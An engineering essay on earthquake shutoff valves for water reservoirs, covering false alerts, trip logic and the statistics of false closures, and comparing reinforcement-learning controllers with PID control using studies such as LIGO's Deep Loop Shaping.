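An earthquake alert can be entirely false. On 4 December 2025, ShakeAlert reported a magnitude 5.9 earthquake near Carson City, Nevada, that had not happened. Reuters reported that phones sounded in the San Francisco Bay Area, some 180 miles away, and that USGS thought it had probably never before issued a wholly false report. The system needs data from at least four sensors before it sends an alert, according to FOX 5 DC's *USGS deletes 5.9 quake in Nevada from its website* (2025), but this requirement evidently did not prevent the error. USGS's *New details about the ShakeAlert System False Alert Delivery* (2026) attributes the error to a combination of issues. By the time staff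 on watch had checked the data and withdrawn the alert, a valve programmed to close on such an alert could already have been moving.

### Requiring two signs

Kobe's water department combined shaking and flow. Ballantyne and Crouse give its rules:

| Reading | Response |
|---|---|
| 40 gal | Alarm for staff |
| 80 gal and an abnormal rate of change in flow | Valve closes |
| 250 gal | Valve closes |

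The loaded truck's shaking, scaled for distance by Caltrans's method, could reach 80 gal within about 2 metres, and a valve chamber beside a road could be that close. The valve would stay open, because at that level the rules also require a change in flow, which the truck would not cause. At 250 gal the rules drop that requirement, presumably because mains are then likely to have broken and the flow meter may have failed. Kobe's weak point was its reliance on one motion instrument for the whole system.

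JWRC's *配水池における緊急遮断弁設置の考え方について教えてください* (2017) warns that vibration can falsely trip a valve that responds to acceleration alone. For utilities adding a valve to an existing reservoir, it recommends a two-stage design in which the valve moves to a middle position when the ground shakes and closes fully only if there is excess flow. A false trip at the first stage then reduces the supply but does not cut it off.

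An early warning can be one of the signs a controller uses to decide whether to close a valve. QuakeLogic's *ESS earthquake monitoring system* can require both the USGS message and local shaking, or just one of them. It can also require at least two of three local sensors to detect the shaking. Requiring both the message and local shaking would have blocked the Nevada alert, because the ground was still. But a controller that waits for local shaking loses the advance notice that the message provides.

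Each extra requirement also makes a missed trip more likely, meaning that the valve stays open when it should close. Suppose that each detector catches 95% of damaging earthquakes and that their failures are independent:

| Rule | Damaging earthquakes caught |
|---|---|
| Both of two detectors | 90% |
| Either of two detectors | 99.8% |
| Two of three detectors | 99.3% |

Requiring two out of three motion sensors to detect shaking before the valve closes protects against a broken sensor, but does little to prevent closures caused by vibration from sources other than earthquakes. A passing road roller, for example, shakes all three sensors if they are in the same chamber.

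Building reservoirs in pairs can make the decision less critical, because one can keep supplying the town if the other's valve closes. In Kobe, all 21 reservoirs with an earthquake valve were paired this way. The valves worked at 18 of them. They were meant to save 3 litres of drinking water per person for seven days, but many residents still complained of having too little water. In the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes, valves at all 21 equipped reservoirs worked and saved drinking water, according to *構造物及び設備の被害状況*, a damage survey by Japan's infrastructure ministry (MLIT). About 326,000 households there still lost their supply after the main shock, when every well in regular use turned cloudy.

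For a new site with only one tank, JWRC suggests two outlets. The upper one, about a third of the way down, stays open for emergency use, and the water below it remains for drinking. In another version, the outlet pipe forms a siphon inside the tank. Once the water falls to the top of the siphon, air enters and stops the flow without a detector. Marin County in California has fitted many tanks with connections for fire engines, so crews can draw water even when the mains are out of service.

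### What gas valves add on false trips

Gas companies and their customers have longer public experience with false trips. The California Seismic Safety Commission reports that heavy trucks or an accidental bump used to set off many earthquake-activated gas valves. It does not consider valves built to the current standard prone to this, but its summary table still lists vibration unrelated to earthquakes as a possible cause of closure, without giving a rate.

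Even a valve that responds only to earthquakes can close needlessly. Engineers cannot accurately predict how much shaking will damage a particular house, so the standard favours closing at lower levels of motion. Aftershocks can also close the valve again after someone has restored the gas.

A bias toward closing the valve is reasonable for gas, because closing it removes fuel from a possible fire. However, the household then loses heating and cooking until a qualified person has checked the pipes. If thousands of valves close together, these checks can take a long time. After some Japanese earthquakes, residents reopened the valves themselves, which is dangerous if a pipe is leaking.

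A water utility can't simply copy the gas industry's preference for closing valves, especially where a single reservoir supplies the hydrants, because closing a water valve can leave firefighters without water. One reservoir valve also affects a whole district, whereas a household gas valve affects one building. But a utility can reopen one large valve far sooner than technicians can visit thousands of homes to restore gas, provided its staff can reach or control the valve and have checked the mains.

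### False closures over fifty years

Damaging earthquakes are so rare that even a very accurate detector can produce mostly false closures. Suppose that a detector decides once a minute whether to close the valve, and wrongly decides to close it once in a million decisions. A year has about 526,000 minutes:

526,000 × 1/1,000,000 = 0.53 false closures a year

If damaging earthquakes are 50 years apart, about 26 false closures occur between one and the next. Even if the detector catches every damaging earthquake, only about 1 closure in 27 is correct.

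Whether 4% is good enough depends on what each mistake costs. Let p be the probability that the mains have broken, B the loss that closing prevents if they have, and C the harm of closing if they have not. Closing is worthwhile when:

p × B > (1 − p) × C, or p > C / (B + C)

If a needless closure does a tenth as much harm as a necessary one prevents, the valve should close only when the probability that closure is necessary exceeds about 9%. If a needless closure does only a hundredth as much harm, because a second reservoir keeps supplying the town, the threshold is about 1%. An alarm that puts the probability between 1% and 9% therefore justifies closing the valve in the second case but not in the first.

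Requiring a second sign of damage before closing the valve can greatly reduce false closures. Suppose the flow meter wrongly indicates a burst during one minute in every thousand, or about nine hours a year. If its errors are unrelated to the motion detector's, requiring both signs cuts the 26 false closures to 0.026. However, some events produce both signs, such as a truck knocking over a hydrant beside the valve chamber, which shakes the sensor and raises the flow.

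### What a learned detector could add

Telling trucks from earthquakes is probably not the most useful task for a learned detector. An ordinary filter already removes much of the vibration from traffic, because most of it is higher in frequency than the most damaging earthquake shaking.

Fixed limits make it harder to tell a burst main from a fire engine drawing water, because both raise the flow. The two may change the pressure differently across the network, and a model trained on data from many flow and pressure sensors might recognise the difference. The model would depend on those sensors and their radio links surviving the earthquake.

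A model could also help choose which valves should close. *EMERGENCY SHUTOFF VALVE CONTROL DEVICE AND EMERGENCY SHUTOFF VALVE CONTROL METHOD* (Yamazaki, Hata and colleagues, 2014), a Japanese patent application, describes a system that calculates this in advance. A central computer compares the water in each reservoir with the emergency needs of its district, works out which valves should close, and sends the results to the sites. When the ground shakes hard enough, each site acts on its stored result. A learned forecast of demand or pipe damage could improve the calculation, and staff would have time to check the result before an earthquake.

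The shortage of data affects false trips and missed trips differently. By a standard statistical rule, if a detector makes no errors in N independent trials, one can be 95% confident that its error rate is below about 3/N. Treating each minute as a trial, a utility would need about 79 million error-free minutes to show that the detector causes less than one false closure in 50 years. That is 150 years of data from one site, or one year from 150 sites. The utility would probably need even more, because errors cluster around events such as roadworks.

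Showing that the rate of missed trips is below 5% takes about 60 damaging earthquakes without a miss. A single site with one such earthquake every 50 years would need 3,000 years. Pooling sites helps less here, because 21 reservoirs shaken by the same earthquake don't provide 21 independent tests. Training also requires records of which mains broke and when, along with the ground motion, flow and pressure at the time. ShakeAlert offers its partners simulated earthquakes, which can test whether a message reaches the valve and closes it, but not whether closing it would have been the right decision.

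A fixed threshold is easier to defend when shaking is the only input, or when a second reservoir limits the harm from a false closure. A technician can put a sensor set to trip at 200 gal on a shaking table, test it at 190 and 210 gal, and repeat the test every year. After a false trip, an investigator can compare the recorded motion with the limit. A threshold can still be badly chosen, but a fire chief and a water engineer can argue about the number beforehand. A learned detector is easiest to justify in a large network with many flow sensors. It could start by advising staff on which district to inspect, because a mistake there would waste some of a crew's time but would not cut off a hydrant.

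Better detection may also be a poor use of money. Ballantyne and Crouse attribute most of the cost of an earthquake valve to the valve and its actuator, and the City of Tualatin, also in Oregon, estimates that retrofitting its six reservoirs would cost $291,666 each. An engineer in the Pacific Northwest told Ballantyne and Crouse that he would rather spend the money on stronger pipe, which is useful from the first day, because the valve might not be needed for a generation or two.

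## How learned controllers fail outside their training conditions

A policy learns only from the conditions that occur in its training. If the valve later sticks more or the sensor becomes noisier, the policy still returns a command, but its training gives no assurance that the command is good. Engineers call this difference between training and operating conditions "distribution shift."

A PID controller can also perform badly when conditions change, but it applies the same formula everywhere, so doubling the error always doubles the proportional response. A neural network's response to an error twice as large as any in its training could be larger, smaller or the same, and an engineer usually has to run the network to find out. *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control* (Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues, 2024) cautions that models built from data may not hold far beyond their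 training conditions. Models built from physical laws are more likely to hold there.

### Unfamiliar conditions in a valve loop

A policy that works well in training can perform badly when sensor readings take longer to arrive. Suppose a policy opens the valve by 2 points per second until the pressure reading recovers. In training, readings arrived one second late, so the valve opened 2 points too far. If a congested radio link adds five seconds to the delay, the valve opens 12 points too far.

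A policy trained on a valve that responds to changes of 0.5 points may make many small corrections, which have no effect once friction from grit has raised the threshold to 3 points. Demand can also differ from the training data. At Noja, the Spanish resort described earlier, a policy trained only on winter data would have to manage the supply for up to 30 times as many people in August.

A neural network needs a number for every input, so the software has to fill in a value when a sensor is missing. If it fills in zero, the policy receives the reading of an empty main. An estimate from the remaining sensors is better, though it also has errors. *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) tested such estimates on three benchmark networks, with a sampling budget of 40%. Measuring the points with the most uncertain estimates gave a typical pressure error of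 0.82 to 1.29 metres, compared with 1.24 to 1.96 metres for points chosen at random. An error of 1.29 metres would move the PID controller from the earlier examples by 2.6 points. After an earthquake, however, the utility doesn't choose which sensors survive, and the losses may all be in one district.

### A simulated water valve beside a railway

The test closest to the case of a shaken water valve appears to be a simulation in *Reinforcement Learning for Control of Valves* (Siraskar, 2020), which compared a neural-network policy with a PID controller on a valve with stiction. The policy received the flow, the error and the accumulated error. Training took 8,430 episodes and 39 hours, with delay and friction increasing in stages. Many earlier attempts had failed to produce a stable policy.

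On a constant setpoint the policy settled in about 220 seconds and the PID controller in about 700, but the policy's output had small ripples. Siraskar traced these mainly to a 2.5-second delay in the process. Other experiments changed the conditions:

| Change | PID controller | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| Noise on the setpoint | Almost no effect | Follows the noise |
| Noise on the command to the valve | Loses its smooth output | Almost no effect |
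| Noise on the measured flow | Similar effect | Similar effect |
| Train vibration, 30–100 Hz | Similar effect | Similar effect, closer to the setpoint |
| New pattern of setpoints | Lags behind | Follows closely, with small ripples |
| Different process after the valve | Reaches different levels, with large errors | Sticks at a flow of about 35 |

The policy coped well with a new pattern of setpoints but performed badly when the process changed. Judging from the process equations, this is probably because it had never needed to open the valve past 35 in training. The flow then settled at 3.8 times the valve position, so a position of 35 gave a flow of about 134, ample for a setpoint of 100. In the replacement process, the flow settles at the valve position itself, so a position of 35 gives a flow of only 35.

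The train result is weaker evidence than it looks because the vibration was a noise signal in a model that contained no shaking pipe or moving water column. Its frequencies were also higher than those of the road traffic, construction work and earthquake described earlier. However, the setpoint test somewhat favoured the PID controller because, unlike the policy, it had a noise filter.

### When a small ripple moves the valve

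The slope of a policy is the change in its command divided by the change in its input. Suppose that the slope is 40 percentage points of valve opening per bar, twice that of the PID controller's proportional term in the earlier examples. A ripple of 0.05 bar in the pressure reading then moves the command by:

40 × 0.05 = 2 points

A valve that responds to changes of 0.5 percentage points in its commanded opening will follow a ripple in the pressure reading. If the ripple swings 0.05 bar each way once a minute, the valve travels 8 percentage points per cycle and 11,520 a day, equivalent to 115 full openings or closings. This movement wears the valve even if the ripple exists only in the sensor.

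The slope of a neural network's output varies with its inputs. It might be 5 points per bar near the usual pressure of 4 bar and 40 points per bar at 3 bar, where training supplied few examples, so a test at normal pressure would miss the steeper slope. Because each layer acts on the output of the one before, three layers that can each triple a change can together multiply it by 27. Two training runs with identical settings may also produce different slopes.

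Training often favours policies whose commands change sharply in response to small changes in input. *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (2026), which describes experiments with a pole balanced on a real moving cart, explains that maximising reward tends to produce "bang-bang" control, in which the command jumps between its extremes. Training a valve controller only to remove pressure error can encourage similar behaviour, because the fastest correction usually earns the most reward. If the simulation uses very small time steps, the command can jump very often. The cart's software smoothed the commands with a low-pass filter, which the researchers considered critical for protecting their equipment.

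### Errors in the simulator

Even valves of the same model can differ more than a simulator allows for. In *Improving a Proportional Integral Controller with Reinforcement Learning*, Daoudi, Mavkov and colleagues (2024) worked with three real car throttle valves with the same part number. Turning the plate to zero degrees took a drive signal of 0.65 on one valve, 0.70 on another and 0.45 on the third. Repeating a signal on the same valve also gave noticeably different angles.

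The researchers avoided simulator error by training the controllers on the valves themselves, for about three hours. The learned controllers beat a tuned proportional-integral controller, whose output oscillated because of friction, and still did so when the researchers added noise to the measurements or commands. The learned controllers also followed setpoints that changed twice as often as in training. This is good evidence that a learned controller can handle real friction and noise, but the tests did not cover ageing or moving a policy from one valve to another. Three hours of trial and error is also harder to arrange on a water main in service than on a car part on a bench.

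Utilities need simulators, but these are often poor. Ledesma and colleagues note that detailed models of water networks are typically unavailable, or too expensive for small utilities. Adding physical knowledge to a learned model does not always help. According to Lawrence and colleagues, using a learned model to correct a physical one may not improve its accuracy when conditions differ drastically from those in training.

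A closer match between simulator and hardware doesn't guarantee a better controller either. *Tune to Learn* (2026) examined robots whose joints have an inner controller, comparable to a valve's positioner. Stiff, heavily damped inner controllers made the joints easier to model accurately. But the researchers suspect that these controllers also amplified the remaining errors by responding to each small deviation with a large force, which pushed the robot further from the conditions it was trained on. A utility could face the same problem if it made its positioners stiffer so that the valves matched the simulator.

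### What the reward leaves out

Siraskar's reward was roughly 1 divided by the error, with a penalty for flows outside the permitted range but none for moving the valve. Cutting the error from 1 to 0.1 therefore raised the reward from 1 to 10. Training with this reward favors policies that keep making tiny corrections. Siraskar concluded that the learned policy tracked the setpoint better but that the PID controller would wear the valve less.

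The cost function for the throttle-valve controllers was similarly incomplete, since it measured only the error in the plate's angle. In *Gym4ReaL*'s water network, the reward accounts for the share of demand supplied and the risk of tanks overflowing, but not for wear on the pumps. A policy that switches the pumps on and off all day can therefore score as well as one that runs them steadily.

Surge is harder to add to a training simulation than wear, because simulators such as EPANET leave out pressure waves. *Optimal Boundary Control for Water Hammer Suppression in Fluid Transmission Pipelines* (2014) models these waves with equations in both time and distance, and optimizes how the valve closes to suppress the surge. Such simulations need short time steps, so training a policy on years of simulated operation would take much longer.

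### Training for noise and change

Randomised simulation is the usual remedy for simulator error. Each training episode uses different values for friction, delay and other properties, so the policy has to work reasonably well across the whole range. The designer still has to guess that range, and one extending 20% either side of the midpoint between the two most different throttle valves would have missed both. A wider range covers more valves but generally makes the policy more cautious on each.

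For noise, the designer can disturb the measurements that the policy receives while still calculating the reward from the true simulated pressure. Chasing noise then lowers the reward. Suppose that the true pressure typically deviates from its setpoint by 0.1 bar and the noise is typically 0.05 bar. By a standard statistical rule, the best estimate of the true deviation is this share of the measured one:

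0.1² / (0.1² + 0.05²) = 0.8

If the valve should ideally open 40 points per bar of true deviation, the policy should therefore learn a slope of 32. This reduces the typical valve movement caused by noise only from 2 points to 1.6.

Giving the policy a memory of its last ten readings helps more. When the pressure is steady, averaging those readings reduces random noise to 0.05 / √10, or 0.016 bar. The best slope is then about 39, and noise typically moves the valve by 0.6 points. The policy still responds almost fully to lasting changes, but it takes longer to detect a sudden drop. Averaging would not remove the slow false waves that aliasing creates.

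Designers can also penalise rapid action. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) includes a penalty on the second difference between commands:

latest command − 2 × previous command + the one before

The second difference of the commands 50, 52, 50 is −4, and for 50, 52, 54 it is zero. Penalising this quantity therefore discourages jitter but not steady movement. That suits a walking robot, but a valve that closes steadily in two seconds incurs almost no penalty and can still cause water hammer. A water utility would also need to penalise or limit closing speed.

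*Learning Smooth Time-Varying Linear Policies with an Action Jacobian Penalty* (2026) compares the main methods for smoothing a learned controller's output. Filtering the output is simple but considerably weakens the response to real disturbances. Penalising the output's rate of change needs manual tuning, because too strong a penalty makes the controller sluggish. Penalising how sharply the output changes with the input needs less tuning for each task, but earlier versions of this method took a long time to train.

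Other robot experiments restricted the commands directly. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer for Muscle-Actuated Robots via Generalized Actuator Networks* (2026), the policy could change its control signal by at most 0.01 per step, at 100 steps a second. *Tune to Learn* found that robots oscillated less after the move from simulation to hardware when the policy issued commands less often, probably because the joints had time to settle. Less frequent commands may also help valves, but they would slow the reaction to a burst. None of these robots had a long column of water behind its actuator, so their success is only weak evidence that the same restrictions would prevent surges.

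### The LIGO mirrors

The best-documented test of a learned controller on equipment sensitive to ground vibration took place at LIGO, an American observatory with sites in Washington State and Louisiana. LIGO uses lasers to compare distances between mirrors 4 kilometres apart, which allows it to detect gravitational waves, tiny distortions of space caused by events such as black hole collisions. In *Improving cosmological reach of a gravitational wave observatory using Deep Loop Shaping*, Buchli, Tracey and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to control the tilt of the Louisiana mirrors.

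The mirrors hang from a series of pendulums, which block most ground vibration above 10 Hz. Slower motion gets through, so a controller has to correct the tilt below about 3 Hz. Between 10 and 30 Hz, the tilt sensor's noise is far larger than the actual tilt, and a controller that responds to that noise shakes the mirror. In LIGO (2025), the Caltech scientist Christopher Wipf compares this problem to the faint hiss of noise-cancelling headphones in a quiet room. It also resembles the ripple that moved the water valve by 2 points.

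The team's solution was to build frequency into the reward. During training, one filter extracted the slow part of the tilt error, and others extracted the parts of the controller's command between 8 and 30 Hz and at higher frequencies. The reward used the command in the 8 to 30 Hz band because the sensor cannot detect the mirror's real tilt there. The size of each filter's output, v, became a score between 0 and 1:

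score = 1 / (1 + 19^(−z)), where z = (bad + good − 2v) / (bad − good)

The designers chose a "good" level for each filter, which scores 0.95, and a "bad" level, which scores 0.05. The reward is the product of the scores, so success in one band cannot easily make up for failure in another. For example, scores of 0.95, 0.95 and 0.05 have an average of 0.65 but a product of only 0.045.

The team trained its control policies in a simulation built from measurements of the real instrument, varying the frequency of an unstable resonance by up to 20% either way and the strength of the ground noise by a factor of up to five. The policy used in December 2024 received the last 256 readings, covering one second. Before installing a policy, the team tested it in simulation with up to ten times the normal ground noise, sudden jolts, and delays of up to about 0.2 seconds. They relied on these tests because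 their method, unlike traditional robust control methods, provides no mathematical prediction of how robust a policy will be.

Buchli and colleagues then gave the network sole control of this tilt on the real instrument. They reported two runs in detail, in "counts", the units of LIGO's digital electronics:

| | 8 August 2024 | 5 December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Data from the learned controller | 55 minutes | 12.5 minutes |
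| Command noise at 10–30 Hz, standard controller | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Command noise at 10–30 Hz, learned controller | 0.16 | 0.025 |
| Reduction | about 4 times | about 32 times |
| Tilt error, standard controller | 11.3 | 11.3 |
| Tilt error, learned controller | 33.5 | 33 |

In narrower parts of the band, the December reduction reached 100-fold. LIGO announced a 30- to 100-fold reduction and an hour-long test, but these came from different runs. An earlier policy ran for nearly an hour and reduced the noise about fourfold.

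The tilt error tripled in both runs. By the team's calibration, an error of 33 counts is about 83 nanoradians, well within the 250-nanoradian limit, so the controller traded accuracy that LIGO did not need for much less noise. The command noise also became less steady over time, which could affect gravitational-wave detection if the instrument becomes more sensitive.

Buchli told Physics World (*LIGO could observe intermediate-mass black holes using artificial intelligence*, 2025) that the controllers worked as well on the hardware as in simulation. The measurements mostly support this, although the match was poorer below 0.1 Hz, where the model left out part of the pendulum system. The method was not yet routine in May 2026, when Reissel, Lantz and colleagues described reinforcement learning for LIGO's control systems as something they were exploring (*From Post Hoc Subtraction to Source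 Suppression*).

### From a mirror to a buried valve

Most traffic and construction vibration lies in LIGO's 10 to 30 Hz band, but the result is less relevant to a roadside valve than this overlap suggests. The pendulums had already removed most of the ground vibration in that band. The learned controller succeeded by no longer responding to sensor noise, and nobody tested it near construction equipment such as a road roller.

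The frequency reward worked partly because the motion to correct was slow and the noise was fast. In a water main, real changes and noise can't be separated as cleanly by speed. A burst can cause a pressure drop as sudden as a false reading from a shaken sensor, and sloshing in a tank can be slow enough to resemble a change in demand. A controller trained to ignore all fast changes might ignore the burst.

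The mirror is also easier to model than a valve. It hangs on glass fibres and electromagnets turn it, so it has no packing or seat where grit could cause stiction. A simple linear model, built from measurements of the instrument, was accurate enough for training, though the team still had to allow for changes of up to 20% in one resonance. A buried valve may stick differently after a winter, and a small utility may have no detailed model of the pipes around it.

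The disturbances in the LIGO tests were mild as well. The simulated ground noise followed a bell-curve distribution, without the irregular jolts of real ground motion, and the real runs took place during normal seismic activity. Just over an hour of ordinary operation provides almost no evidence about a few seconds of strong earthquake shaking, or about wear over years.

Failure would also do less harm at LIGO than in a water supply. If the mirrors drift too far out of position, the observatory typically needs 30 to 90 minutes before it can measure again, and astronomers lose data. A valve wrongly closed for that long could leave firefighters without water.

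The frequency reward may still be useful to a utility. To discourage the 115 strokes a day in the earlier example, a designer could penalise valve commands that reverse within a minute and score the pressure error over longer periods. This would also slow the response to a burst main, so the utility would need a separate trigger for emergency closure.

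## Why engineers prefer PID and other readable controllers

Most engineers would use a PID controller for the valves and tanks in the earlier examples, even if a neural network held the setpoint more closely in simulation. This is partly habit, but a PID controller also has practical advantages in a wet chamber beside a road, several of which engineers can quantify.

### What engineers report

In March 2018, the industry committee of IFAC, the International Federation of Automatic Control, asked its 77 members which control technologies had a high impact in practice. Samad, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *Industry Engagement with Control Research*, report the 66 replies:

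| Technology | High impact now | High impact expected |
|---|---|---|
| PID control | 91% | 78% |
| Model-predictive control | 62% | 85% |
| Fault detection | 48% | 78% |
| Intelligent control | 24% | 59% |
| Adaptive control | 18% | 44% |

A model-predictive controller uses a model of the plant to work out the best series of commands for the period ahead, carries out the first one, and then recalculates. The term "intelligent control" usually covers neural networks and some older methods.

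The survey measured the opinions of committee members, about half of whom had worked in process plants. IFAC (2019) explains that the committee included PID only for comparison with the advanced methods. It also says the forecast covers five years, whereas the text of the later article says ten. Siraskar cites a 2002 paper on Honeywell's experience, which put PID at more than 95% of industrial controllers in use.

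Interest has since moved toward artificial intelligence and machine learning, which topped the list of leading automation technologies in the 2025 career and salary survey by the trade magazine Control Engineering (2025). The survey is weak evidence of which controllers operate valves, and the magazine still covers PID, with part 17 of a series on it in the same issue.

Better tracking alone may not persuade a plant to change its controller. In a second IFAC survey, the 31 respondents from the process industry ranked cost reduction as the main reason to improve their next generation of products and processes, ahead of quality and reliability. For a water utility, holding the pressure within 0.2 metres instead of 0.5 is worth paying for only if it reduces leaks, energy use or repairs.

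### Fewer numbers to set and repair

A PID controller has three constants. According to the IEEE Control Systems Society (2019), PID controllers have succeeded because they work reasonably well in most applications, generally need no model of the process, and are fairly easy to tune by established rules.

Even a small neural network has far more numbers. The one that Al-Tamari and Kadour (2026), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation*, trained to balance a simulated pole on a cart has four inputs, two layers of 256 units and one output:

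(4 × 256 + 256) + (256 × 256 + 256) + (256 + 1) = 67,329 numbers

If a valve starts to oscillate after a crew fits a new actuator, a technician can halve the proportional gain, watch the pressure for an hour, and restore the old value if the change doesn't help. None of the neural network's 67,329 parameters has such a clear meaning, so the usual repair is to retrain the network. Retraining can also change how the network behaves in conditions it used to handle well, so engineers have to test those conditions again.

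Retraining can be slow too. Siraskar ran 163 trials trying to get a stable valve policy, some lasting more than 20 hours, and discovered by accident that training settled quickly with the simulated delay set to zero. A small utility that depends on a visiting contractor could hardly repeat that process after every valve repair.

Limited hardware is a weaker reason to prefer PID than it used to be. Samad and colleagues note that embedded processors are often several generations behind desktop ones, partly because they must survive harsh environments. As late as 2012, several thermostat manufacturers used 8-bit chips in some products. At four bytes per number, the pole-balancing network needs about 269 kilobytes, more than many 8-bit chips can store. A modern field computer could run it easily, since computing ten commands a second takes fewer than a million multiplications per second. Replacing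 old equipment across hundreds of valve chambers would still cost money.

PID controllers also fail in ways that engineers know well. Suppose that a burst main holds the pressure 10 metres below the setpoint for five minutes, with the valve already fully open. With the integral constant from the earlier example, 0.1 points per second for each metre of error, the sum grows by:

0.1 × 10 × 300 = 300 points

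The valve can't open past 100%, so the extra 300 points have no effect until a crew isolates the burst and the pressure rises. If it rises to 5 metres above the setpoint, the integral term takes another ten minutes to lose the excess, and the valve stays fully open until then. Engineers call this windup and usually prevent it by not adding to the sum while the valve is at its limit. A technician can test that fix in an afternoon. A neural policy that takes the accumulated error as an input, as Siraskar's does, can have the same problem, but its response to an unusually large sum depends on its training.

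### How far a loop is from instability

For a simple loop, an engineer can calculate how much stronger the controller's response could become before the loop turned unstable. Take a tank whose pumps respond in proportion to the error in its level. Each metre of error makes the level change by 0.01 metres per second, so the gain, K, is 0.01 per second. Every command takes 30 seconds to have an effect. The error e then follows this rule:

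rate of change of e = −K × (e 30 seconds ago)

The error dies away when the gain is low, but when it is high, the delay makes each swing in the level larger than the last. At a gain in between, the swings stay the same size indefinitely.

To find it, let the error be sin(ωt), where ω sets how fast it swings. Its rate of change is ω cos(ωt). If 30 seconds is exactly a quarter of a cycle, the old error is −cos(ωt), and the right-hand side of the rule becomes K cos(ωt). The two sides match when K equals ω. A quarter cycle of 30 seconds makes a full cycle of 120, so the critical gain is:

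K = 2π / 120 = 0.052 per second

The gain can therefore rise about 5.2 times before the loop becomes unstable. Engineers call this factor the gain margin.

The margin shows which changes the loop can tolerate. If a crew drains half of a two-compartment tank for cleaning, the same flow changes the level twice as fast, which doubles the gain and cuts the margin to 2.6. A delay of 60 seconds instead of 30 would halve the margin again, to 1.3. An operator who types 0.1 instead of 0.01 raises the gain tenfold and makes the level oscillate more and more widely until the pumps reach their limits.

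The calculation assumes that the equipment responds in proportion to the command. A sticking valve doesn't respond that way, so the valve in the earlier example could oscillate indefinitely no matter how low its integral constant was.

### Why a neural policy has no single margin

A neural policy's gain is its slope, which changes with the inputs. Wafi (2026), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Smith-Predictor Delay Compensation*, points out that an engineer can't put a neural network directly into the formula for a linear stability margin. The formula applies only to a straight-line approximation of the network around one operating point, and only if that approximation is justified.

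The policy in the previous section had a slope of 5 points per bar at 4 bar and 40 at 3 bar. Suppose its loop has a gain margin of 5.2 at 4 bar. If the utility lowers the setpoint to 3 bar at night to reduce leakage, the gain rises eightfold, which exceeds the margin, and the loop becomes unstable although nobody has changed the controller. An engineer could calculate the margin at many operating points, but the hotel cooling policy has 21 inputs, and testing ten values of each in every combination would take 10²¹ calculations.

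Siraskar obtained a stability margin for the valve policy by fitting linear models to the recorded behaviour of the controller and the plant. The margin was 10.9 decibels, or a factor of about 3.5, which suggested a fairly stable loop. None of the three earlier studies in Siraskar's review had evaluated stability. But Siraskar's margin described only the fitted models and did not indicate that the policy would fail when the process changed. A margin for a PID controller would not cover every process change either.

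Wafi tested delay on the same kind of simulated valve, using a policy trained without delay. The policy worked up to a delay of about 20 seconds and then deteriorated. The conventional controllers also deteriorated and became unstable at a delay of 300 seconds. PID is therefore vulnerable to delay too, but an engineer who knows the process can estimate before installation how much delay it can tolerate.

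Wafi derives a stability condition for neural policies that holds for any delay if the network's slope is small enough everywhere. The condition applies only to plants that settle on their own, which excludes tanks, because a tank's level keeps rising as long as more water enters than leaves.

### Two comparisons with PID

In Siraskar's 2020 comparison, the learned policy settled faster than the PID controller, but the study is now mostly of historical interest. A Scopus search for reinforcement learning, valves and control in August 2020 returned only 18 results.

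The PID controller in that comparison was tuned cautiously by MATLAB's automatic tool, which set its proportional constant to 0.36. One standard tuning rule for fast control divides the process's time constant by its gain and by twice its delay:

156.46 / (3.8163 × 2 × 2.5) = 8.2

This is more than 20 times the constant in the test. A value of 8.2 might be too harsh for a valve with so much friction, but a value between the two would probably have narrowed the performance gap. Part of the learned policy's advantage may therefore have come from being compared with a slow controller.

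A newer study, *Augmenting PID Control with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Gu, Hernandez and colleagues, 2026), used a learned policy to improve a PID controller. It used the Industrial Benchmark, a simulated plant designed to be as hard to control as a real one, with delayed effects and conflicting goals. The controller has to move an output from 50 to 70 and hold it there while limiting energy consumption and wear. It has three commands, each between −1 and +1. "Velocity" drives the output, "gain" sets how responsive the plant is, and "shift" adjusts an internal calibration.

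The researchers first had to replace the benchmark's reward, because it counted only consumption and wear and so encouraged the controller to do nothing. At each step, their version deducts:

(error / 10)² + 0.005 × consumption + 0.005 × wear

They trained three reinforcement-learning algorithms 50 times each, for 35,000 steps per run, and scored every finished policy on one 200-step episode. The first algorithm gave inconsistent results. With the other two, DDPG and TD3, runs either succeeded or failed depending on the random starting point. One failed TD3 policy drove the output to 100 instead of 70. That error alone lowers the score by 9 points a step, or 1,800 over the episode.

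The best learned policy set gain to −1 and shift to +1 and left them there. The researchers fixed those two settings, retuned a PID controller to handle the velocity, and compared the total rewards, where a number closer to zero is better:

| Controller | Total reward |
|---|---|
| PID, gain and shift at zero | −291.56 |
| Best learned policy (TD3) | −204.92 |
| PID with the learned policy's settings | −203.46 |

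The third controller matched the best learned policy without needing a neural network to run the plant. Gu and colleagues call the two results statistically identical, but one episode for each can't establish that. They work for Liveline Technologies, which sells AI for manufacturing and funded the study, and the plant was simulated.

The result is also weaker evidence that reinforcement learning is needed than it first appears. Both settings the policy found are at the ends of their permitted ranges. An engineer who tried −1, 0 and +1 for each setting would have tested only nine combinations, including the one the policy chose. The study did not compare its method with such a search. A harder problem, with the best settings away from the ends of their ranges, would better test what learning adds.

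The failed runs do not prove that a learned controller would be unreliable in service. Training stops before installation, so a utility could train 50 policies and install one that worked. The researchers selected their PID constants in a similar way, from 100 combinations. However, it is hard to recognise a good policy when the simulator is imperfect, and the utility would have to do so again after each retraining.

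### Trees, formulas and distilled policies

Some researchers try to keep the benefits of training in a controller that people can read. One option is a decision tree, a series of if-then tests that ends in a command. For example, a tree for a pumping station might run two pumps if the tank is below 2 metres and it is before 6 a.m.

Researchers often obtain the tree by distillation. They train a neural network, record its commands in many situations, and fit a tree that imitates them. A well-trained network rarely lets the pole lean far, so a tree fitted only to its normal operation would have no examples of how to recover. Al-Tamari and Kadour therefore added random errors to the network's commands while recording, so that the recordings would include recoveries.

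Their tree was at most seven questions deep, and it kept the pole up in all 50 test runs. But a tree has a limited set of commands, and the force switched direction rapidly while the pole rocked back and forth, whereas the network had balanced it smoothly. The two researchers warn that such rapid switching could cause severe wear in real hardware. Their work is a student project on a textbook problem, and it inconsistently reports rocking of about 0.5 radians each way, although a run counts as a failure at 0.209.

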